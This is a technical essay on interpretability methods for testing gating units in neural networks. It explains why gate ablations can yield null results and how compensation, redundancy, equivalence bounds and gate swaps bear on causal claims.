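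To test whether the keys caused this, Traylor and colleagues changed a "store" to an "ignore" in a copy of the input, recorded the resulting keys, and inserted only those keys into the run on the original input. The second layer's attention moved away from the edited step in every case. Changing the register in the same way also redirected attention, so the keys carried both the instruction and the register. The queries determined which register the model looked up.

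Keys that keep "ignored" symbols out thus act as an input gate, and queries act as an output gate. But the model has no separate multiplier that an experimenter could clamp. When a key blocks attention to one step, that attention must shift to other steps, whereas an LSTM forget gate can close without opening anything else.

Research from 2026 on introspective awareness, a language model's ability to detect and report on its own internal states, also describes certain features, which are patterns in a model's activity, as "gates" because of their effect on other parts of the computation, not because they are gating units in the architecture. Suppressing such a feature removes a pattern that many neurons may produce together, so it provides no direct evidence about the silu gate in any one of them.

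## Working out why an edit changed nothing

An edit that leaves behaviour unchanged has at least seven possible explanations, and only one of them is that the unit plays no part in the behaviour. The table lists them in the order worth checking, easiest first. More than one can apply at once.

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Run that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit never took effect, or hardly moved the gate | Outputs are identical or nearly so | Read the gate back during the run, then clamp it further from its usual value |
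| The measure is saturated | Accuracy is near 0% or 100% | Score the same run by logit difference |
| The stimuli don't call on the unit | The gate stays in a narrow range | Test on inputs where the gate departs most from its average |
| The gated signal was near zero | The gate moves but the product doesn't | Repeat where the signal is large |
| Later layers compensated | Later layers' outputs shift | Freeze them at their original values |
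| Another unit carries the same information | Freezing reveals no loss | Ablate both units together |
| The unit plays no part in this behaviour | All the runs above find nothing | Bound the effect and run a positive control |

### Did the edit reach the gate?

Sometimes the code has a bug. For example, a script may change a copy of the gate's value after the network has used the original. The outputs then match the unedited run to the last decimal place, which rarely happens after a real change.

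An edit applied in the wrong place is harder to spot, because the outputs do change. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code for ablating the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, after the layer had already mixed its heads together. The correct edit zeroes the head's slice before the mixing. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

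Huang's corrected code comes with automatic tests. They check that the edit zeroes the whole chosen slice, that the values around it stay unchanged, and that removing the edit restores the original output. The same tests suit gates, along with a check that patching a gate with its own value changes nothing.

An edit can also work as intended but be too small to change the output. Suppose a forget gate normally sits at 0.98 and the experimenter clamps it at 1. After five steps, the cell keeps 100% of its content instead of 90.4%, so the network may well choose the same verb even if that choice depends on this cell. The same clamp is a much stronger test over fifty steps, because the unedited cell would keep only 36%. Clamping the gate at 0.5 would be a stronger test even over five steps, because the cell would keep only 3%.

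If a gate has the same value on every input, clamping it at its average reproduces the original run exactly. A gate that is always at 0.98 may be vital for preserving a memory, but only clamping it at a different value can show this.

### Could the measure and the sentences reveal an effect?

Suppose an edit cuts the logit difference between "are" and "is" from 6 to 4. If these are the only two possible outputs, the probability of "are" falls from 0.998 to 0.982. Accuracy doesn't change and the loss rises by only 0.016 nats, although the logit difference has fallen by a third. Rescoring the saved outputs by logit difference would reveal this effect without a new run. Testing harder sentences could also reveal it, since a drop of 2 flips the answer wherever the original difference was below 2.

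Accuracy can also be at its minimum before the edit. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 addition questions correctly, so no ablation could have lowered its score. The log-probability of the right answers averaged −7.44 nats and could still have fallen.

An edit can change individual answers without changing average accuracy if the gains and losses cancel. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairs of published test results. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the compressed model got a different set of questions right. A gate edit that helped with singular subjects as much as it hurt with plural ones would also leave the average unchanged. Experimenters should count the answers that changed and score singular and plural subjects separately.

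An edit may change nothing because the test sentences don't need the unit. The English LSTM, for example, handled easy sentences without unit 776 or unit 988, and losing its long-memory units did more harm than a random ablation only at the ends of sentences. One sign of this is a gate that barely moves across the test sentences but varies widely in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that an attention head contributes substantially on only a few tokens, so they scored each head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. For a gate, one can similarly find the passages where its value is furthest from its average and repeat the edit there.

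### Did the gate have anything to pass?

Changing a gate from g to g′ changes its product with the signal u by (g′ − g)·u. If u is 0.01, even opening the gate from 0 to 1 adds only 0.01. Similarly, editing an LSTM's forget gate changes nothing when the cell is empty, perhaps because the input gate stayed closed at the subject.

The change can also disappear just after the multiplication. If a cell's output gate is at 0.02, erasing a stored value of 1 changes the cell's output by only 0.015. A change to the stored value also has little effect on the output if the value is so large that its tanh stays near its limit.

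Recording the gate, the signal, their product and the cell's output with and without the edit shows where the change is lost. The experimenter can then repeat the edit on inputs with a large signal, or patch in a large signal from another input before editing the gate. If the edit now changes the output, the gate works but had little signal to act on in the original test. Ablating the whole unit would not have shown this, because silencing a unit whose output is already near zero also changes nothing.

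### Did later layers make up the loss?

An edit can pass all these checks, change a unit's output substantially and still barely affect the answer, because later parts of the network compensate for the change. Suppose a gated neuron in a transformer contributes 3 to a logit difference of 5, and the experimenter closes its gate.

| | Edited neuron | Later layers | Everything else | Logit difference |
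|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Gate closed | 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Gate closed, later layers frozen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Editing the neuron has a direct effect of lowering the logit difference by 3, but the later layers add back 2.5 in response, so the total drop is only 0.5. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter records the later layers' outputs in an unedited run and holds them at those values while repeating the edit. The logit difference then falls by the full 3.

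McGrath and colleagues measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the token that the intact model ranked first.

One study measured each layer's direct effect by passing the layer's output straight to the model's final scoring step. It measured the total effect by replacing that output with the layer's output on 15 other prompts and letting the rest of the model respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because losing a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

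The gap arose because later layers compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance.

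The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so its compensation did not come from training with units missing. But McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so their results don't show how much compensation follows an edit to a single gate.

Their simplest model shows that a null result needn't involve any reaction to damage. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the ablated part and f is a later one. In what they call erasure, f is always −x, so y is zero whether or not x is present. In self-repair, f is zero while x is intact and takes on x's original value when x is removed. If f is frozen at its original value, ablating x lowers y by the same amount in both cases. We can distinguish them by checking f in the unedited run, where it equals −x under erasure and zero under self-repair.

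Freezing everything downstream of a gate guarantees a null result if the gate has no direct connection to the output, as with an LSTM's forget gate. The experimenter can instead hold the other cells' outputs at their recorded values, so that the change travels only through the edited cell. If the network's preference for the right verb falls much further than it did when the other cells were free to change, those cells had been compensating for the edit.

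### Why networks compensate

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads in several families of language models, using ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's lost contribution, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

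Some of this compensation is a by-product of rescaling. Removing a head usually makes the token's representation smaller, so bringing it back to the standard size amplifies everything else. With S for the size before the ablation and S′ for the size after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

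The replacement value affects how often rescaling boosts the remaining signals. For one head in a small model, this happened on 91% of the tokens studied when the replacement came from other text, 99% when it was the average and 100% when it was zero. Zeroing is therefore more likely than the other two to produce a misleading null result. A standard LSTM has no such rescaling step, so this explanation does not apply to the English LSTM.

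Compensation also occurs when a later part stops opposing the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons, which vary by prompt, often account for much of this compensation. Attention heads can also compensate this way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, after removing the three heads that contribute most to the right name. Two later heads that normally suppress the name accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

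Other heads in the same network act as backups. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing those three heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is stronger evidence of compensation than the rise alone, because it shows that the backups' response kept the logit difference from falling further.

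Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup units do the same thing all along, rather than switching on when something breaks. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' outputs in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on its opposite, and measured how later units responded.

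The later units' responses changed almost linearly with edit strength, whereas a unit that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those counteracted the edited neurons. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the logit difference by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 under the strongest edits. Lines fitted at three edit strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

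Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, and chose the later units because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the figure of 52 out of 68 may not be typical. They also edited each neuron's whole output, which combines the gate and the signal. But if gates behave similarly, compensation will grow in proportion to the edit, so a larger edit within the natural range won't overcome it and freezing will still be necessary.

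### Is there another copy, or no role at all?

Two units can carry the same information without either changing when the other is removed. Freezing the second unit then reveals nothing, because its contribution never changed.

If ablating a unit changes nothing but patching it changes the output, this suggests that another component also carries the information, unless the patch worked through a dormant pathway. Suppose two units each add 0.5 to a logit difference of 1 in favour of "are". Removing either unit leaves 0.5, and the network still predicts "are". If the unit's value on a singular sentence would subtract 1, patching in that value gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the network predicts "is". *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for any number of units from two upwards, it is possible for every single patch to flip the answer when no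 single ablation does.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that tests of single units in the intact network can't always distinguish a backup unit from an irrelevant one. Both can have the same activations and gradients, and ablating either one alone can change nothing. In such cases they differ only when the main unit is ablated too, so distinguishing them requires joint ablation.

If joint ablation also has no effect, the most likely remaining explanation is that the unit plays no part in the behaviour. The unit could still have a partner among those not tested, and the conclusion covers only the inputs and edits used in the experiment. Even this limited claim requires the experimenter to show that the method could have detected an effect and how large an effect the results rule out.

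### Putting a bound on the effect

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because a test with a small sample can miss a real difference. Singh recommends an equivalence test instead. The experimenter first sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

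Suppose the margin is a change of 0.05 in the logit difference and the standard error is 0.02. The 90% interval then extends 0.033 on either side of the estimate.

| Estimated change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.023 to 0.043 | Any effect is smaller than the margin |
| 0.03 | −0.003 to 0.063 | Inconclusive |
| 0.09 | 0.057 to 0.123 | The effect is larger than the margin |

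An ordinary significance test would treat the first two rows alike, since neither interval excludes zero.

For accuracy, Singh gives the number of paired test items needed for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · √d / m)²

Here d is the share of items that only one of the two networks gets right, and m is the margin. If a gate edit changes whether the answer is right on 1% of sentences, confirming equivalence within one percentage point takes 619 sentences. Halving the margin raises this to 2,474. The test needs more sentences if the networks' true accuracies differ, even by less than the margin.

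Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, instead calculated its margins afterwards, as the narrowest range its data could support, and calls them exclusion bounds. For one comparison, the data excluded effects of 0.174 standard deviations or more, but that doesn't establish that smaller effects are unimportant. Another bound was 0.427, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

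A margin can also be too wide. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing tokens to specialised parts of a language model. Five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were equivalent at margins of 0.03 and 0.05. To check sensitivity, the paper also tested a different type of router, which lowered the loss by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). This router isn't equivalent at a margin of 0.03, but it would be at 0.05, despite the clear difference in loss.

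The evidence that Δ edits have a small effect in Mamba-2 partly meets this standard. After the start token, Jiang and Zhang measured a 95% interval for the effect of −0.02 to 0.09 nats in the larger model. That would have supported equivalence within 0.1 nats if they had declared that margin in advance.

### Showing that the method can find something

A positive control is a case with a known effect, run through the same procedure. If the procedure doesn't detect that effect, a null result elsewhere is weak evidence that there was no effect.

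*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ablated patterns of activity in Pythia language models that seemed to represent particular words, and checked whether predictions of each pattern's word got worse by more than other predictions did. The test found this specific effect for 45% of the patterns, compared with 0.5% of controls matched for activity. The other 55% may have had no specific effect, or the test may have missed it. The rate also ranged from 24% to 58% across layers and models, which could reflect differences in the patterns or in the test's sensitivity. The paper therefore also ran the test on positive controls.

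Finding a positive control for a single gate is difficult, because none of the LSTM studies described here showed that forcing one gate changes the verb. An experimenter can instead build a control by hand-setting the weights of a tiny LSTM so that it answers correctly only if a single forget gate stays open. Closing that gate with the same code should make the network answer incorrectly. This checks the code, but not whether the sentences and the measure are sensitive enough to detect an effect in the real network.

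Scaling down unit 776's output in steps, to 90%, then 80%, and so on, would show how small an effect the experiment can detect. Silencing the unit lowers accuracy by 44 points on some sentences, which is too large an effect to show whether the experiment could detect a one-point drop. Scaling edits the whole unit, so it complements the hand-built gate but doesn't replace it.

### When the damage is misleading

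The reverse mistake is to find an effect and credit the gate with a role it doesn't have. This can happen when the gate is clamped at an extreme value. Suppose a forget gate is at 0.98 after plural subjects and 0.90 after singular ones. Setting it to 0 after a plural subject moves it about 12 times as far as the natural difference. If the network then fails, that is weak evidence that it uses the difference between 0.98 and 0.90.

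Ahmad and colleagues make this point about ablation in general. On their scale, replacing a neuron's value with zero or an average is a dose whose size the experimenter didn't choose and which varies between pairs of statements. Even a small displacement is a large dose when the two natural values are close together.

A gate with no role can cause damage in this way. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron's gate is normally near zero, and the experimenter clamps it at 5 while its signal is 4. The neuron now adds 20 times its output weights. If those weights have size 1 and are perpendicular to a representation of size 10, the new representation has size √(10² + 20²), or about 22. The next rescaling step then shrinks the original representation to 45% of its usual strength. Performance could fall on every task, although the neuron contributed almost nothing before the edit.

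Damage to unrelated tasks is therefore a warning sign. A more direct check is to repeat the clamp inside the gate's usual range, for example at its 10th and 90th percentiles, or to patch in values from other inputs. Kousar and Zia's size-matched control for whole blocks can also be adapted to gates, by changing other gates in the same layer until their neurons' outputs have changed by the same amount. If this does as much harm, the damage reflects the size of the disturbance and not the particular gate.

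Software can flag unusual values automatically, but the simplest rules don't suit gates well. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, records the mean and spread of each component's activations and flags patched values more than two standard deviations from the mean. If a gate switches between nearly open and nearly closed, this rule would accept the mean even though the gate never takes that value. The library then labels a flagged edit as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score, so a flagged edit to a gate that really does play a large role would also get this label.

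Better detectors of misleading interventions need test cases with known answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides some by establishing which interventions are misleading, then scores detection methods against them. Whether an intervention is misleading can also depend on the claim being tested. Grant and colleagues point out that an abnormal value may leave a layer's overall output unchanged while altering the individual calculations inside it. Such an edit is harmless if the claim is about the layer, but not if it is about those calculations.

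If the damage disappears when the edit keeps the gate within its usual range, the result is null, and the experimenter has to check the same seven explanations before concluding that the gate does nothing.

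## Testing whether gating units are distinct or redundant

If two gating units can stand in for each other, editing them one at a time may reveal nothing about either. Four tests can show how two units are related, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

- Joint ablation removes both units at once, which takes one more run than removing each alone.
- When two candidate sets overlap, the experimenter can ablate only the parts they don't share, which takes two more runs.
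- A test for double dissociation needs a second task, to check whether losing each unit harms a different one.
- A gate swap records one unit's gate at every step and forces those values into another unit. It also needs control swaps.

### Three pairs with the same total loss

Suppose removing units A and B together lowers performance by 10 points. The drop from removing each one alone depends on how the units are related.

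| | A alone | B alone | Both | Both minus the sum | Shapley share of A | Shapley share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Independent | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| In series | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 5 | 5 |

Two LSTM cells that store the same grammatical number could be redundant, with each able to replace the other. Within a single cell, closing either the input gate or the output gate keeps the number from influencing the verb form, so neither gate can replace the other.

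The effects of the single ablations add up to 0, 10 and 20, although the true total is always 10. Adding them up therefore omits the effect of backup units and double-counts the effect of units in series.

Shapley shares, which come from game theory, divide the total damage among the units by averaging the damage each one adds over every order in which the units could be removed. With two units, A adds the damage it does alone if it is removed first, and the joint damage minus B's damage alone if it is removed second. For backups, A's share is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, and for units in series it is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The shares always add up to the total, and a unit that contributes nothing to any group gets zero. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies this method to neural networks. In Llama-3.2-1B, each of the four critical units that Qin and colleagues masked did at most 0.03 nats of damage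 alone, but would get a share of about 2.8.

Each unit's share of the joint damage is the same whether the units back each other up or work in series, so an experimenter also needs the interaction, which is the joint damage minus the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. Exact shares require testing every subset of units, which takes 4,096 runs for 12 units. For larger groups, researchers have to sample removal orders at random.

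The interaction can depend on the measure. Suppose the logit difference between the only two possible words is 4, and two independent units contribute 2 each. Removing one leaves 2 and removing both leaves 0, so the effects add exactly. But removing one raises the loss by 0.11 nats and removing both raises it by 0.68, about three times the sum of the separate effects, so judged by loss these units would look like backups for each other. The interaction is also noisier than a single effect because it combines four measurements instead of two. If the measurement errors are independent, estimating the interaction to the same precision takes twice as many sentences.

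### Two opposite meanings of "redundant"

When two sets of heads back each other up, silencing both does more damage than the sum of the damages from silencing each alone. Jiang and Zhang found this pattern at newlines when they silenced the outputs of the start specialists and dual heads in the larger Mamba-2 model (9.36 nats against a sum of 6.63), but they took it as evidence that the two sets are "not redundant".

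*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) interprets the pattern the other way, as redundancy. In its network, ablating a single readable unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, while ablating a whole block did more damage than the total from ablating its parts separately. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, which simulates brain lesions, also treats greater combined damage as a sign that several structures can support one function, but it calls this "degenerate".

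The opposite usage, which treats a joint effect below the sum of the individual effects as redundancy, makes sense for experiments that restore units instead of removing them. If two units back each other up and both are missing, restoring either one gains 10, and restoring both also gains only 10 rather than 20. In ablations, redundancy should instead make the joint damage exceed the sum of the individual damages.

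*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, applies the restoration rule to ablations. Removing two attention heads separately produced shifts in the model's predictions that added up to 0.019 on the paper's measure, while removing them together produced a shift of only 0.004. The paper describes the heads as "mutually substitutable". But at least one of the separate shifts must have been 0.0095 or more, so removing both heads disturbed the model less than removing that one alone. Heads that back each other up wouldn't produce this result, but heads that push in opposite directions might, because removing both would partly restore the balance.

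The Mamba-2 result is harder to classify. Silencing the start specialists alone hurt performance a lot, so the dual heads can't fully replace them. But silencing the dual heads lowered the loss when the specialists were active and raised it by 1.86 nats when the specialists were also silenced. The dual heads may partly compensate for the loss of the specialists, or they may have a separate function and normally interfere with the specialists.

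To help decide, the experimenter could silence the specialists while holding the dual heads' outputs at their values from an unedited run. If this does more damage than silencing the specialists alone, the dual heads had been compensating. If it doesn't, they might still hold a permanent copy of the same information. To check, the experimenter could patch the dual heads from a text where no newline follows, once with the specialists working and once with them silenced. If the dual heads hold a copy, patching them should affect newline predictions much more when the specialists are silenced. Both tests edit outputs, so testing redundancy between the gates would require the same steps with Δ.

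### Interactions hidden in a single patch

Interactions also affect patches of a single component, because the rest of the network acts as the second unit. That is why the two directions of patching can give such different results. Vaidvanathan and colleagues express the relationship as:

measured effect = pure effect + interaction with the rest of the network

Inserting the second input's value into the original run gives the measured effect, and the reverse patch gives the pure effect. For the GPT-2 small head on the task with Mary and John, these were 0.29 and 2.58, so the interaction is about −2.3. The head can have a large effect by itself, but losing it changes the result little while the rest of the network has the right input.

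By contrast, the heads that detect a repeated name have a pure effect of almost zero. Restoring one of them does almost nothing unless other heads are also working, so most of its measured effect comes from interaction with those heads.

Each direction of patching therefore misses a different group of heads. Ranking the 144 heads by measured effect puts four known backup heads between 15th and 128th, while ranking by pure effect puts them between 4th and 12th. But ranking by pure effect drops eight of the nine heads that handle the repeated name out of the top 26, the number of heads in the known circuit.

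However, a negative interaction doesn't identify a head's partner. Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the main name-moving heads and measured the four backup heads again. Three of them had almost exactly the same effect as before, so they weren't taking over from those heads. A different backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another head went from harming the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, a sign change like that of the dual heads in Mamba-2.

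Joint ablation also revealed heads that work in series. In all 36 pairings of a head that handles the repeated name with a later head that uses this signal, removing both did less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is working but push towards the wrong name when it is removed.

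Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend using these interactions as evidence about how components work together rather than trying to eliminate them. They patched whole heads, but the same reasoning applies to a gate because its effect always depends on the signal it multiplies.

### Ablating what two sets don't share

If two selection methods pick overlapping sets of units, and ablating either set damages the model, the shared units might cause all the damage. To test this, researchers can ablate the units that only the first method picked, then separately ablate those that only the second picked. When Jiang and Zhang did this in Mamba-2, at least one of these two groups still mattered in every comparison.

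This doesn't mean the two sets back each other up. Silencing either full set did considerable damage, which a perfect backup would have prevented. Two sets in series, or two independent sets, could also produce this result.

For newlines in the larger model, the 13 heads shared by the specialist and most active sets seem to interact differently with the rest of each set. All figures here are increases in loss beyond that from silencing random sets of the same size. Silencing the shared heads raised loss by 3.40 nats and silencing the remaining specialists raised it by 6.58, but silencing all the specialists raised it by only 6.79, less than the sum of 9.98, which looks like units in series. Silencing the remaining most active heads raised loss by 1.68 nats, but silencing all the most active heads raised it by 7.34, more than the 5.08 expected from adding the effects of the two parts, which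 looks like partial backup.

Silencing both remainders while leaving the shared heads intact would show how the remainders interact. If they are independent, the combined effect would be about 8.3 nats. A much smaller effect would suggest that they work in series, and a much larger one that they partly compensate for each other.

### Many masks that work

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) looked for sufficient sets of attention heads without choosing candidates in advance. They kept the model's weights fixed, multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers to improve the model's predictions. Despite its name, the method scales whole heads and doesn't edit any gate that the model computes.

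They then continued the training in two ways, once pushing the multipliers slightly towards 1 and once slightly towards 0. A head helps with the task if its multiplier stays high both times, and interferes if it stays low both times. If the multiplier follows the push, the head is irrelevant given the other heads that remain.

The researchers repeated this ten times with different random seeds on four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the models.

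| Task | Heads that helped in every run | Heads that helped in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.7% to 1.5% | 68% to 73% |
| Common sense | 3.0% to 18.7% | 57% to 75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3% to 38.3% | 74% to 81% |

Heads that back each other up would produce this kind of variation. The push towards 0 lets a mask drop one of two backups, and chance determines which, so each helps in only some runs. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets with little overlap. They describe this as low modularity, meaning that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

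Some of the variation may come from the training procedure, since a head near the cutoff can fall on either side of it. The share of heads that help at least once also tends to grow with the number of runs. A mask shows that a set of heads can do the task when other heads are turned down, but the intact model may do it differently. The mathematics results are better evidence for stable roles, because up to 38% of the heads were needed in every run.

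### Every subset of twelve neurons

Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such an effect requires and whether other neurons could produce it. Yavuz used smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. The edits changed each neuron's output after the gate and the signal had been multiplied, and only at the last token of the question.

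In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from unrelated capital questions changed almost nothing. These values were nearly the same on every question, so the model depended on a constant signal, with no sign that it contained information about a particular city.

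The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone, identifying the main character. This made the model rank the intermediate answer, "Simba", above the right one. This happened in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while patching random neurons never had this effect.

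Patches from unrelated two-step questions also reduced the preference for the right answer, by a median of 85% to 92% depending on the model, compared with 152% to 189% for the matching patches. A reduction above 100% reverses the preference. About half of the effect therefore seems to be general disruption, though the estimates are very uncertain.

The groups' effects transferred well to rephrasings but poorly to different questions. When Yavuz applied a group to another two-step question, using values from that question's own first step, the preference fell by a median of only 9% to 18%.

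The smallest subset of neurons that reversed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference.

Those subsets aren't necessarily backups, because the neurons' effects were close to additive and few pairs interacted noticeably. Suppose a model scores the right answer 3.5 higher than the wrong one, and patching each of 12 independent neurons lowers this gap by 1. Patching any four neurons reverses the ranking, so the group contains three separate subsets that can each reverse it. If the gap were 6.5, reversing the ranking would take seven neurons, and a group of 12 would be too small to contain two separate subsets.

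Separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original preference was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data. Still, finding several sufficient subsets may reflect the model's confidence as much as redundancy.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists infer that two brain areas are relatively independent when damage to one impairs speech production but not comprehension, and damage to the other does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that this inference, called double dissociation, traditionally assumes that the brain consists of separate modules. Critics dispute that assumption. According to *Systemic neuropsychology*, double dissociations can also arise in distributed networks without separate modules.

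Accuracy can show a perfect double dissociation between two gating units even when both contribute to both tasks. Suppose task 1 succeeds if 3A + B is above 2, and task 2 succeeds if A + 3B is above 2. Both units normally have a value of 1, so both scores are 4. Removing A lowers the first score to 1 and the second to 3, so only task 1 fails. Removing B makes only task 2 fail. Because removing either unit lowers both scores, logit differences would show the overlap, which makes them a better measure for this test than accuracy.

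The value used to replace a unit's activation can also create a dissociation. Setting units 776 and 988 in the English LSTM to zero may be why they seem to handle plural and singular subjects separately. Holding each unit at its average instead might reduce accuracy on both kinds of sentence and make the dissociation disappear.

Nam and colleagues trained masks to separate two ways Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could learn a task, such as turning singular nouns into plurals. The model could learn from ten examples or from an instruction with one example. Each mask had to preserve performance with one type of prompt and destroy it with the other. The researchers trained each mask on five tasks and tested it on a sixth.

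With the singular–plural task held out, the mask meant to preserve learning from examples worked well. Accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and to 0% with instructions. The opposite mask lowered accuracy to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions. Both masks worked well on only two of the six tasks, translating English into French and changing verbs from present to past. The two abilities seem to rely on partly separate heads, but how separate they are depends on the task.

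For two gating units, the equivalent experiment would be to clamp each gate in turn and measure performance on both tasks each time. The clamps should move the two gates equally far from their usual values.

### Swapping gate values

The earlier tests can be run on whole units, but a gate swap tests whether two gates respond to the same conditions. The experimenter records unit A's gate values at each step, then substitutes them for unit B's on the same input, leaving B's signal alone. If behaviour doesn't change, A's gate can replace B's, at least on the inputs tested.

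Before replacing gate B's values with another gate's, the experimenter should adjust the new values to match B's usual average and spread. Otherwise, replacing a gate that is usually at 0.3 with one that is usually at 0.9 would mostly test the change in level. In Mamba-2, it makes sense to swap only the input-dependent part of Δ and let each head keep its own learned bias.

A successful swap is also weak evidence that two gates are redundant if both barely vary. Replacing the nearly constant neurons in the capital-city experiment, for example, had no effect. The test therefore needs inputs on which the two gates differ, and control swaps from other gates in the same layer. If the control swaps are also harmless, the test can't show that the two gates are specially related.

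The English LSTM would be a good place to try swapping gates between units. Unit 1150 has unusually strong connections to the forget gates of both number units, and both gates must stay open until the verb, so swapping them might do little harm. The input gates open for different subjects, so swapping them should prevent each unit from storing its own grammatical number. These results would show that two units can have interchangeable forget gates and hold information over the same period without being backups for each other, because they store different information.

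### A few specialised units or many working together

Units 776 and 988 in the English LSTM are good evidence that some units have specific roles, although the same network spreads short-range agreement across at least ten other units.

In larger transformers, the effect of ablating a single neuron can be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 feed-forward neurons. Each ablation removed the whole unit, after the gate and signal had been multiplied. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024 nats, well below the 0.0001 that rounding alone could produce. Rankings of single neurons based on two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

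Mishra argues that the neurons' effects cancel out. Ablating a group of 100 neurons usually raised the loss, but the sum of the single-neuron effects was negative in all 50 groups tested. Each sum includes 100 values that are mostly too small to measure reliably, so a tiny systematic error in each value could also make the sum negative. The evidence that single neurons are hard to rank is stronger than the evidence for cancellation.

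*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* recommends removing a feature from every unit that carries it, instead of removing units. The feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and the experimenter subtracts the activity's component along that direction. To apply this to gates, the experimenter could subtract the component only from the input to the gates. All the gates would then stop responding to that feature, while the gated signals could still carry it.

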